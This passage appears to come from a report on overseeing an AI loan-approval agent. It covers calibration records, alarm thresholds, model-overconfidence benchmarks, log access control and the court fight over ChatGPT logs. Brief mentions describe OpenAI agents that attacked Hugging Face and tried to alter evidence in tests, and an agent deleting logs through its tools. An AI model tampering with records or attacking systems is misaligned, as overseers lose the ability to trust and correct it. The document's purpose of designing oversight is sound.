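- The Brier score is 34 / 200, or 0.170. With 180 right figures it would have been 0.090.

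Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the agent were really right 90 per cent of the time, the share of right figures in a sample of 200 would vary by chance with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. The gap is almost five times as large, and chance would produce one like it less than once in ten thousand samples. With only 20 cases, the standard error is about 6.7 points, and a well-calibrated agent would get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time, so a board that hears of 16 right figures out of 20 should ask for more cases.

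Now suppose the lending unit drops 20 of the 40 errors from the log. The record shows 160 right figures out of 180, or 88.9 per cent, and the Brier score falls to 17.8 / 180, or 0.099. The remaining gap of 1.1 points could easily be due to chance. A board that saw only this record would think the agent was well calibrated.

### Keeping the record honest

To prevent this, somebody outside the lending unit has to decide which cases count. The internal auditors could draw 200 application numbers at random from the website's records before anybody knows the results. The report would then have to list every number, either with a result or marked as unresolved. If 20 cases are unresolved and the agent got 160 of the other 180 right, its accuracy is between 80 per cent (if it got all 20 wrong) and 90 per cent (if it got all 20 right). The report should give both limits.

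The list should also include cases in which the agent declines to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models four-option multiple-choice questions and scored each refusal as a random guess with 25 per cent confidence. Leaving refusals out would have given an unfair advantage to the models that most often refused difficult questions.

The unit could also improve its score by editing the forecasts afterwards. If it lowered the stated confidence in the 40 wrong figures from 90 to 50 per cent, the Brier score would fall to 0.058. The bank should therefore seal each day's forecasts by sending their fingerprint to the auditors before anybody checks an income.

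The results should come from people or records outside the unit, and somebody should check those results too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on questions about invented financial documents, and found that his marking software had failed some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Careless marking could make a good agent look overconfident, while a bad agent's errors could go unnoticed if the marking is lenient.

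An accurate average can still hide a fault that affects one group. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants were employees and 50 were self-employed. The agent got 135 of the employees' incomes right, matching the 90 per cent it stated, but only 25 of the self-employed applicants' incomes. The overall gap of 10 points comes entirely from a gap of 40 points among self-employed applicants, whose files often lack payslips.

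Results for different model versions should also be kept separate. If a supplier updates the model in the middle of the month, good results before the update can hide poor ones after it. Newer models are not always better calibrated. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of the 15 models, behind Google's previous-generation models.

### The threshold of an alarm

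Calibration records can also test an alarm. Suppose the harness holds back a letter and alerts a loan officer whenever the agent's confidence in the income figure falls below a set level, the threshold. If the figure is wrong and no alarm sounds, that is a miss. If the alarm sounds for a correct figure, that is a false alarm. For a month with 1,200 applications and 60 wrong figures, the record might look like this:

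| Alarm sounds below | Wrong figures caught | Misses | False alarms | Total alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 48 | 12 | 180 | 228 |
| 70% confidence | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

The lower threshold saves the officers 178 checks but lets 28 more wrong figures through. The bank might reasonably choose either threshold, depending on how much a wrong refusal harms the applicant and how many officers it has. But if the lending unit lowers the threshold without telling anyone, the risk committee will see alarms fall from 228 to 50 and may conclude that the agent has improved.

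The log needs to record every change of threshold, with the old and new values, the time, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. Staff should keep results from before and after the change separate. They can also apply the new threshold to last month's cases to see what it would have missed.

Officers who check only the cases that set off the alarm will never discover a miss. The auditors' random list solves this problem because it includes cases in which no alarm sounded.

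### Rare disasters

Calibration records reveal common errors much better than rare ones. Suppose the auditors examine 300 independent cases and find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the board can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. The bank handles about 15,600 applications a year, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean 156 serious failures a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the auditors would need about 30,000 clean cases, almost two years of applications. Similarly, Sánchez reviewed 25 answers that his marking software had passed and found no mistakes, but he calculated that up to roughly 13 per cent of the answers it passed could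 still be wrong.

Real cases are also rarely independent. If the agent misreads a tax form that applicants submit only in April, a board can't detect the error from 300 clean cases in March. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had become stuck on impossible problems, so testing them only on solvable problems might not have shown what they would do.

These measures also ignore how much harm an error does. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a disastrous mistake at 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. The estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but on average it worsens the Brier score by less than 0.0001. For failures this rare and serious, a board needs tests designed to cause them, and stop conditions that do not depend on the agent's confidence.

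### How well current models know their limits

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted how long a person would live and stated the chance that the prediction was close. In the hardest version, they gave an average chance of 34.2 per cent when the true chance was 9.6 per cent. A supplier's good results on easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable the system's stated confidence is on files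 with missing payslips.

Some newer models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each of their models 200 questions three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions, reports models' calibration error as well as their accuracy. Late in 2026 the most accurate model got 54.8 per cent of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 points. The second most accurate got 46.5 per cent right and had an error of 20 points. A bank that chose the more accurate model would have more reason to check that model's stated confidence.

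Agents have to complete many steps, and their predictions can be much further off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents based on three models. Another agent based on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct. Sánchez asked his six models 41 questions, three times each, and in one version placed the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. The table gives his results for two models in that version, counting only answers with at least 90 per cent confidence.

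| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Actually right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Programming | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Programming | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents | 98.4% | 81.4% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | Financial documents | 93.5% | 88.9% | Sánchez |

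The two tasks are too different to compare all five models. Sánchez's marking errors may also have made his models look somewhat less accurate than they were. When a wrong answer in the buried version came with a stated confidence, that confidence was at least 80 per cent in 72 per cent of cases. That share fell to about half under a provisional corrected marking.

Small models, which a bank might run on its own computers to protect applicants' privacy, seem to need more checking. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success before starting tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 was too confident by 13 points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two small models were too confident by 22 to 41 points.

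In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 per cent or more, so an alarm that sounded only below 70 per cent would have missed them. For the reviewing agent, that share fell from 72 to 45 per cent when it was asked to look for bugs rather than to judge whether the work was correct. A second opinion from another model might not help much. When three models made predictions before the work began, in 87 per cent of cases they all agreed on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

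A model's average calibration error can also differ from its error at the confidence level where the bank would rely on it most. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. The bank should therefore measure calibration separately for the cases it plans to let through unchecked.

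### Correcting overconfidence

Overconfidence is often easy to correct on average. If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time when it states 90, the bank can read every "90" as "80". Kaddour and colleagues applied a more refined version of this to GPT's reviews, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction did not make the reviews better at distinguishing good work from bad. When one successful and one failed piece of work were compared at random, the successful one had the higher estimate about 58 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

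An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and always states 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a loan officer choose which files to check. The board should therefore also ask whether errors are more common among cases with low stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' confidence to rank cases, and treating it as a probability only after correcting it. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that the bank should also test the ranking.

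Training may help with both problems. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to predict whether it would eventually complete tasks in a simulated household. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It learned to recognise which tasks it would probably fail, but still had trouble telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. The bank would need to run such a test on its own files and repeat it after each update.

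### What regulators require

Rules that expressly require calibration records for AI agents are hard to find, though specialised rules, such as those on medical devices, may include this requirement. The logging article of the EU's AI Act does not specifically require a record of stated confidence or later results.

American banking guidance describes much of the right procedure but excludes the loan agent. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and considering changes if results fall outside the bank's own limits. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. It also no longer sets explicit expectations for boards, according to *Banking Regulators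 Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a note by the consultancy Patomak. The Federal Reserve lets each bank choose suitable controls for the excluded systems, so the bank's board could adopt the same procedure for its agent.

### A page for the board

The auditors' report for March could fit on one page. In this example, the alarm sounds when confidence is below 80 per cent, and a stop cuts off the agent's access to the mail system until a person has checked the waiting letters.

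| Figure | March | Review if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed cases with a result | 200 of 200 | More than 2% are unresolved | More than 10% are unresolved |
| All applicants, stated and right | 90% and 80% | The gap exceeds 4.2 points | The gap exceeds 6.4 points |
| Employees, 150 cases | 90% and 90% | The gap exceeds 4.9 points | The gap exceeds 7.3 points |
| Self-employed, 50 cases | 90% and 50% | The gap exceeds 8.5 points | The gap exceeds 12.7 points |
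| Brier score | 0.170 | It is clearly worse than last month's | No separate limit |
| Alarm at 80% | 0 errors caught, 40 missed, 0 false alarms | It misses more than half of the errors | No separate limit |
| Changes to the model, instructions or threshold | None | Any change | Any change without approval |
| Serious failures | None in 200 cases, so a rate of up to 1.5% is still possible | Any near miss | Any serious failure |

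An overconfidence gap of more than two standard errors triggers a review, and one of more than three triggers a stop. These limits are larger for small groups because chance has more effect there. If the bank checks ten groups of this size every month, a well-calibrated agent will set off about three unnecessary reviews a year, but probably less than one unnecessary stop. With thousands of cases, even a trivial gap would exceed these limits, so a large bank should also set a minimum gap that matters to applicants.

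Without the limits for unresolved cases, the lending unit could avoid a stop by withholding documents. The other figures are starting points, and the bank should adjust them to the harm a wrong refusal does and the cost of having officers send the letters.

In March, the gaps for all applicants and for the self-employed would both trigger a stop. The table also shows that the alarm is useless, because the agent stated 90 per cent confidence for every figure and so never fell below the threshold. A good calibration record should not override another stop condition, such as the limit on refusals of self-employed applicants, because an agent can read every income correctly and still refuse people on unlawful grounds.

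Whoever has the power to restart the agent should first see test results for the repaired version. The auditors can run it on old files whose correct incomes they already know, without waiting for new applicants. They should choose files the engineers did not use in the repair, since an agent can read familiar files correctly and still misread the next blank payslip.

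## How much each reader should be allowed to see

That test would show the auditors the payslips, addresses and bank statements of loan applicants who never agreed to help check an AI agent. Most other ways of checking the agent have the same drawback. People who can read more of a log can find more faults, but they can also leak more personal information, trade secrets and dangerous material. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access that a task requires. This is hard to apply to oversight, because somebody looking for an unknown fault can't say in advance which records will reveal it.

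### Controlling who reads a log

Access control consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine who may read, copy or change a record. The most common kind, role-based permission, attaches rights to a job. For example, a loan officer can open the applications assigned to them and loses that right when they move to another department.

People who check the agent should work from a read-only copy of its logs. As the harness writes each entry, it also sends a copy to a second store, which the internal auditors control. The harness's credential for that store lets it add entries but not read, change or delete them. The auditors can search the entries but can't alter them.

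Neither the lending unit's staff nor the agent should be able to edit or delete this copy, because both may have a reason to. The staff have lending targets to meet, and in the July tests OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter the evidence. According to Zhao and colleagues, trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who can alter it.

Denying an agent access to the log store may not be enough to protect the logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. An agent without permission to open the log could still delete it if one of its tools runs commands on the same server.

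For the most sensitive steps, the bank can require approval by two people. An internal auditor who wants to export full loan files might need the consent of the bank's data protection officer, so that one careless or corrupt person can't do it. Waiting for a second approval is too slow in an emergency. If wrong letters are going out at night, the officer on duty may need files that their role doesn't normally cover. The system can open those files immediately for an hour and alert an auditor, who reviews the reason the next day. Hospitals use the same arrangement for patients' records. Without the review, staff will soon use emergency access routinely.

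The bank should also log who reads the log. This discourages staff from looking up their neighbours, and after a leak it shows who had the data. Access to this second log should also be restricted, because if the lending managers can see that a director has opened twelve files from one branch, they know what the director suspects.

Retention limits reduce what anyone can leak, because the bank deletes the content of old files after a fixed time. A legal hold suspends deletion when the records may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. In a tamper-evident log, the bank can encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and later destroy the key. The encrypted entries still match their fingerprints, but nobody can read the entries.

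### Six readers of the loan agent's records

The table shows one reasonable way for the bank to divide access to the logs. Event metadata means the time, file number, tool, result and approver of each step, but not the text of the application.

| Reader | Summary figures | Event metadata | Full content | Model reasoning | Calibration records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-duty operator | Own team's | Assigned applications | Assigned applications; others in an emergency | Developer's summary, for assigned applications | Current error rates, but not the auditors' list of cases |
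| Internal auditor | All | All | All, with a logged reason | All stored summaries | All |
| Board committee | All | On request | A random sample and any file it asks for, normally without names | Summaries for those files | Results by group and model version |
| Outside auditor | All | All for the audited period | Whatever the audit needs, on the bank's premises | Stored summaries; raw text only from the developer | All for the audited period |
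| Public authority | All | All | On a reasoned request | Stored summaries; more from the developer if the law allows | All |
| Affected customer | Published figures | Own application | Own application | None, but a tested reason for the decision | Published error rates |

The board committee's access to full content is the most contested permission. Directors who see only summaries depend on the managers who write them. At OpenAI, Helen Toner had to ask for the documents to discover that two approvals were missing. A Delaware director already has a legal right to demand such records, so the remaining question is what the committee should read routinely.

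It is impractical for a part-time director to read the whole log. The agent handles 300 applications a week and records 20 entries for each, or 6,000 in total, and a director who browsed them would learn more about a few applicants' finances than about the agent. Directors also sit on other companies' boards and take papers home, so confidential information could leak. Company lawyers may have a less respectable reason to keep directors away from the log, since bad faith is easier to prove against a director who saw evidence of a violation and did nothing.

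A right to sample avoids most of these problems. Suppose the committee's secretary picks the files of 30 refused self-employed applicants at random, and the payslip error caused one in ten such refusals. The chance that at least one of the 30 files shows the error is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the error caused only one refusal in a hundred, the chance falls to 26 per cent, so the committee also needs the power to ask for particular files when somebody gives it a lead. Directors should be able to do both without the managers' consent, but should open the whole log only when a sample or a lead gives them reason to.

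The officer on duty doesn't see the auditors' list of cases, because staff who knew which 200 applications the auditors had drawn could take special care over them. The customer doesn't see the model's reasoning, because it may not reflect why the model made its decision. A customer who reads "unstable income" might spend months fixing the wrong problem. The bank can instead fill in the blank payslip field, run the application again, and tell the customer if the result changes.

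Outside auditors need to see the content of the logs as well as the metadata. In the Hugging Face case, metadata alone could have shown how much the agents communicated, but the investigators had to read the agents' reasoning to find out why they attacked.

### The fight over ChatGPT's conversation logs

The largest public dispute over how much a reader may see began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their products, and a federal court in Manhattan now hears that case together with similar ones. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs so they could show how often it had reproduced their work. OpenAI was still deleting conversations as usual, including those that users had chosen to delete.

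On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Sam Altman called it an inappropriate request that set a bad precedent. A few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they were not parties. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

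OpenAI and the news organisations suing it argued about how many conversations it should hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the news organisations later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

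Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Lee explains that even unrelated conversations could show what people use ChatGPT for, and so whether it competes with newspapers. Judge Stein thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order governed the use of the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whom the government wiretaps, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

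OpenAI used an AI tool to remove the identifying details. The version it delivered on 15 December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, almost a thousand for each conversation in the sample, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. In their motion for sanctions, the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) complain that this version still hides some of their own names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

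Others objected that the redactions could never be enough. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the order, argues that with a little work somebody can trace much of almost any "anonymized" dataset back to individuals. In 2006 AOL published users' searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters from The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from hers. Somebody who tells a chatbot about an illness, a job and a small town may be just as easy to find. The risk is lower here, though not zero, because the conversations went to lawyers and experts under a court order rather than to the public.

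In a letter to Judge Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence. In a July 2026 motion, they allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs when it had tools to do so and had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations by June 2023. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order, and that it replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals or because of a processing error. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the logs show substantial copying.

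*OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars on the process (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. In September the parties asked Judge Stein to rule on the main copyright questions without a trial, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that he would soon consider them.

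OpenAI chose what to redact, and the plaintiffs learned how much was missing only when the sample arrived. Whoever is right about the deletions, a neutral expert could first have run the redaction tool on a thousand conversations and let both sides check whether the results protected users and remained readable.

### Personal data

Data protection law limits the bank even when no one is suing it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data no longer than necessary. Audits are still allowed, but the bank has to justify what it gives each reader.

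The usual compromise is to replace names with numbers and remove other identifying details. An auditor can still see that the agent read a blank payslip as zero. But identifying details are often the ones that reveal discrimination. Without surnames and postcodes, the auditor can't test whether the agent refuses people from one district or of one ethnic background more often than others.

The bank could also keep the files and answer the auditor's questions about them, but even totals can reveal information about one person. If 31 self-employed applicants were refused in March, and the total falls to 30 when the auditor leaves out one address, the auditor learns that the applicant who lives there was refused. Differential privacy, a technique from 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of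 any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where the bank chooses ε. For a count, the bank can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero.

With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the scale is 2. A reported count of 400 refusals would be within 6 of the true number about 95 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough to follow a trend. But the noise would be 3 or more either way about 22 per cent of the time, so the auditor couldn't reliably tell whether three letters were missing from the log or none. Each question also adds to the privacy loss, so the bank would have to limit the number of questions or add more noise. An auditor who never sees a file will ask only about faults they have already thought of.

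A company's privacy objections carry less weight if it shares the same data freely for its own purposes. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They allege that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, a claim no court has yet tested.

### Trade secrets

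A developer may fear that logs and training data will show competitors how its product works. It can offer a secure room, where outsiders read the material on the developer's machines and take nothing away. OpenAI required the news organisations to inspect its training data this way, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this wiped only a temporary drive the Times was using incorrectly. It says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

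Either way, the party under examination controlled the machines. Under that arrangement, a reader will struggle to find anything that requires long searches, unusual software or comparison with outside records. The reader also needs somebody to explain the data. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

European law offers another approach when the reader is a customer. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If the credit agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much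 she could see. This keeps the secret from competitors, but the applicant can't challenge a mistake in anything withheld from her, and the authority or judge may not recognise it.

### Legal privilege

After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers hire the investigators. American law protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the underlying facts have no such protection. The investigators' interviews and conclusions may therefore be privileged, but the bank's log does not become privileged just because a lawyer asked for a copy.

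Courts sometimes reject a company's claim that a report is legally protected from disclosure. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to explain what had happened. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant.

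A company that wants to cooperate can hand over the logs and a factual summary but withhold its lawyers' analysis. The reader can then reconstruct what the agent did, but may not learn who knew about it. The bank's log might show that an update dropped the income field, while an engineer's warning against the update appears only in an interview note.

American banking law has a better solution, which lets a bank show privileged material to its supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. Most courts don't protect disclosures to other agencies this way, so an AI developer that gives its lawyers' report to a safety agency may later have to give it to plaintiffs too. Congress could extend the banking rule to AI incidents. The supervisor would then see everything, but the people harmed still would not.

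### Dangerous content

Logs can also contain instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. A California court faced this problem after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. The province, a school district and individual plaintiffs are suing, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the ChatGPT logs sealed.

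On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. She allowed redactions only for operational guidance on making explosives or other weapons and for one person's name, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The plaintiffs had also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge rejected this because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor were a central issue in the case. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police took no position on sealing.

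The redactions are narrow, but they cover the passages that show how much practical help ChatGPT gave, so the public will have to rely on the court and the experts in the case for that. This is sensible for public readers, but it would not work for an auditor checking whether a model helps people build weapons, because the auditor needs the dangerous text as evidence. A developer can give that auditor the full text in a secure room and publish a severity rating. Other readers then have to trust the auditor's judgement.

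### What aviation protects

Aviation has long dealt with a similar problem in handling recordings of pilots' voices in airliner cockpits. Accident investigators may hear everything, but in the United States, federal law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the audio. The board publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. People suing over a crash can get more only if a judge reviews it privately and decides they need it for a fair trial, and the judge must then restrict its use. Under its own rules, the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

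The law protects the flight data recorder, which logs altitude, speed and the position of the controls, much less than the voice recorder. The voice recorder captures people at work, sometimes in the last minutes of their lives.

The protection helps pilots accept a microphone in their workplace and speak freely in front of it. Nobody can measure how much more freely they speak, because no comparable airline system operates without the protection. It also requires the public and the victims' families to trust the board's choice of what is relevant. And it can't help if the recording is gone. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anybody saved the audio. Congress required 25-hour recorders later that year.

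For the bank, the comparison with aviation supports protecting what employees tell investigators about the payslip error, so that the engineer who approved the update has less reason to stay silent. It doesn't support secrecy about the agent's tool calls, which are closer to flight data. The agent has no privacy to protect, though the applicants in its log do. Aviation's protection also depends on an investigator who is independent of the airline and has a legal right to the whole recording, so the comparison doesn't support a company that restricts its logs without accepting such an investigator.

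### What would settle the dispute

Some disagreements about access are over facts that researchers could measure, though no experiment can determine how much an applicant's privacy is worth. Researchers could plant several kinds of fault in a set of loan records, such as incomes misread as zero, false approvals, and refusals that depend on a postcode. Different groups of auditors would get summary figures, metadata, a random sample of files, every file without identifying details, or everything. The researchers would count the faults each group found and the hours it took, while a separate team tried to identify applicants from the same material. If removing identifying details hid few faults and defeated most attempts to identify applicants, routine access to the originals would be hard to justify. If it hid most of the refusals that depended on a postcode, at least one independent reader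 would need the originals.

The ChatGPT case could provide an answer sooner. A neutral expert could run OpenAI's proposed search from October 2025 on the 20 million conversations and compare the matches with the evidence that the judge or jury eventually relies on. If the conversations that didn't match added nothing to that evidence, OpenAI's narrower offer would have spared millions of users from having their conversations disclosed, without harming the case. If they affect the finding on whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, Judge Wang was right to insist on the whole sample.
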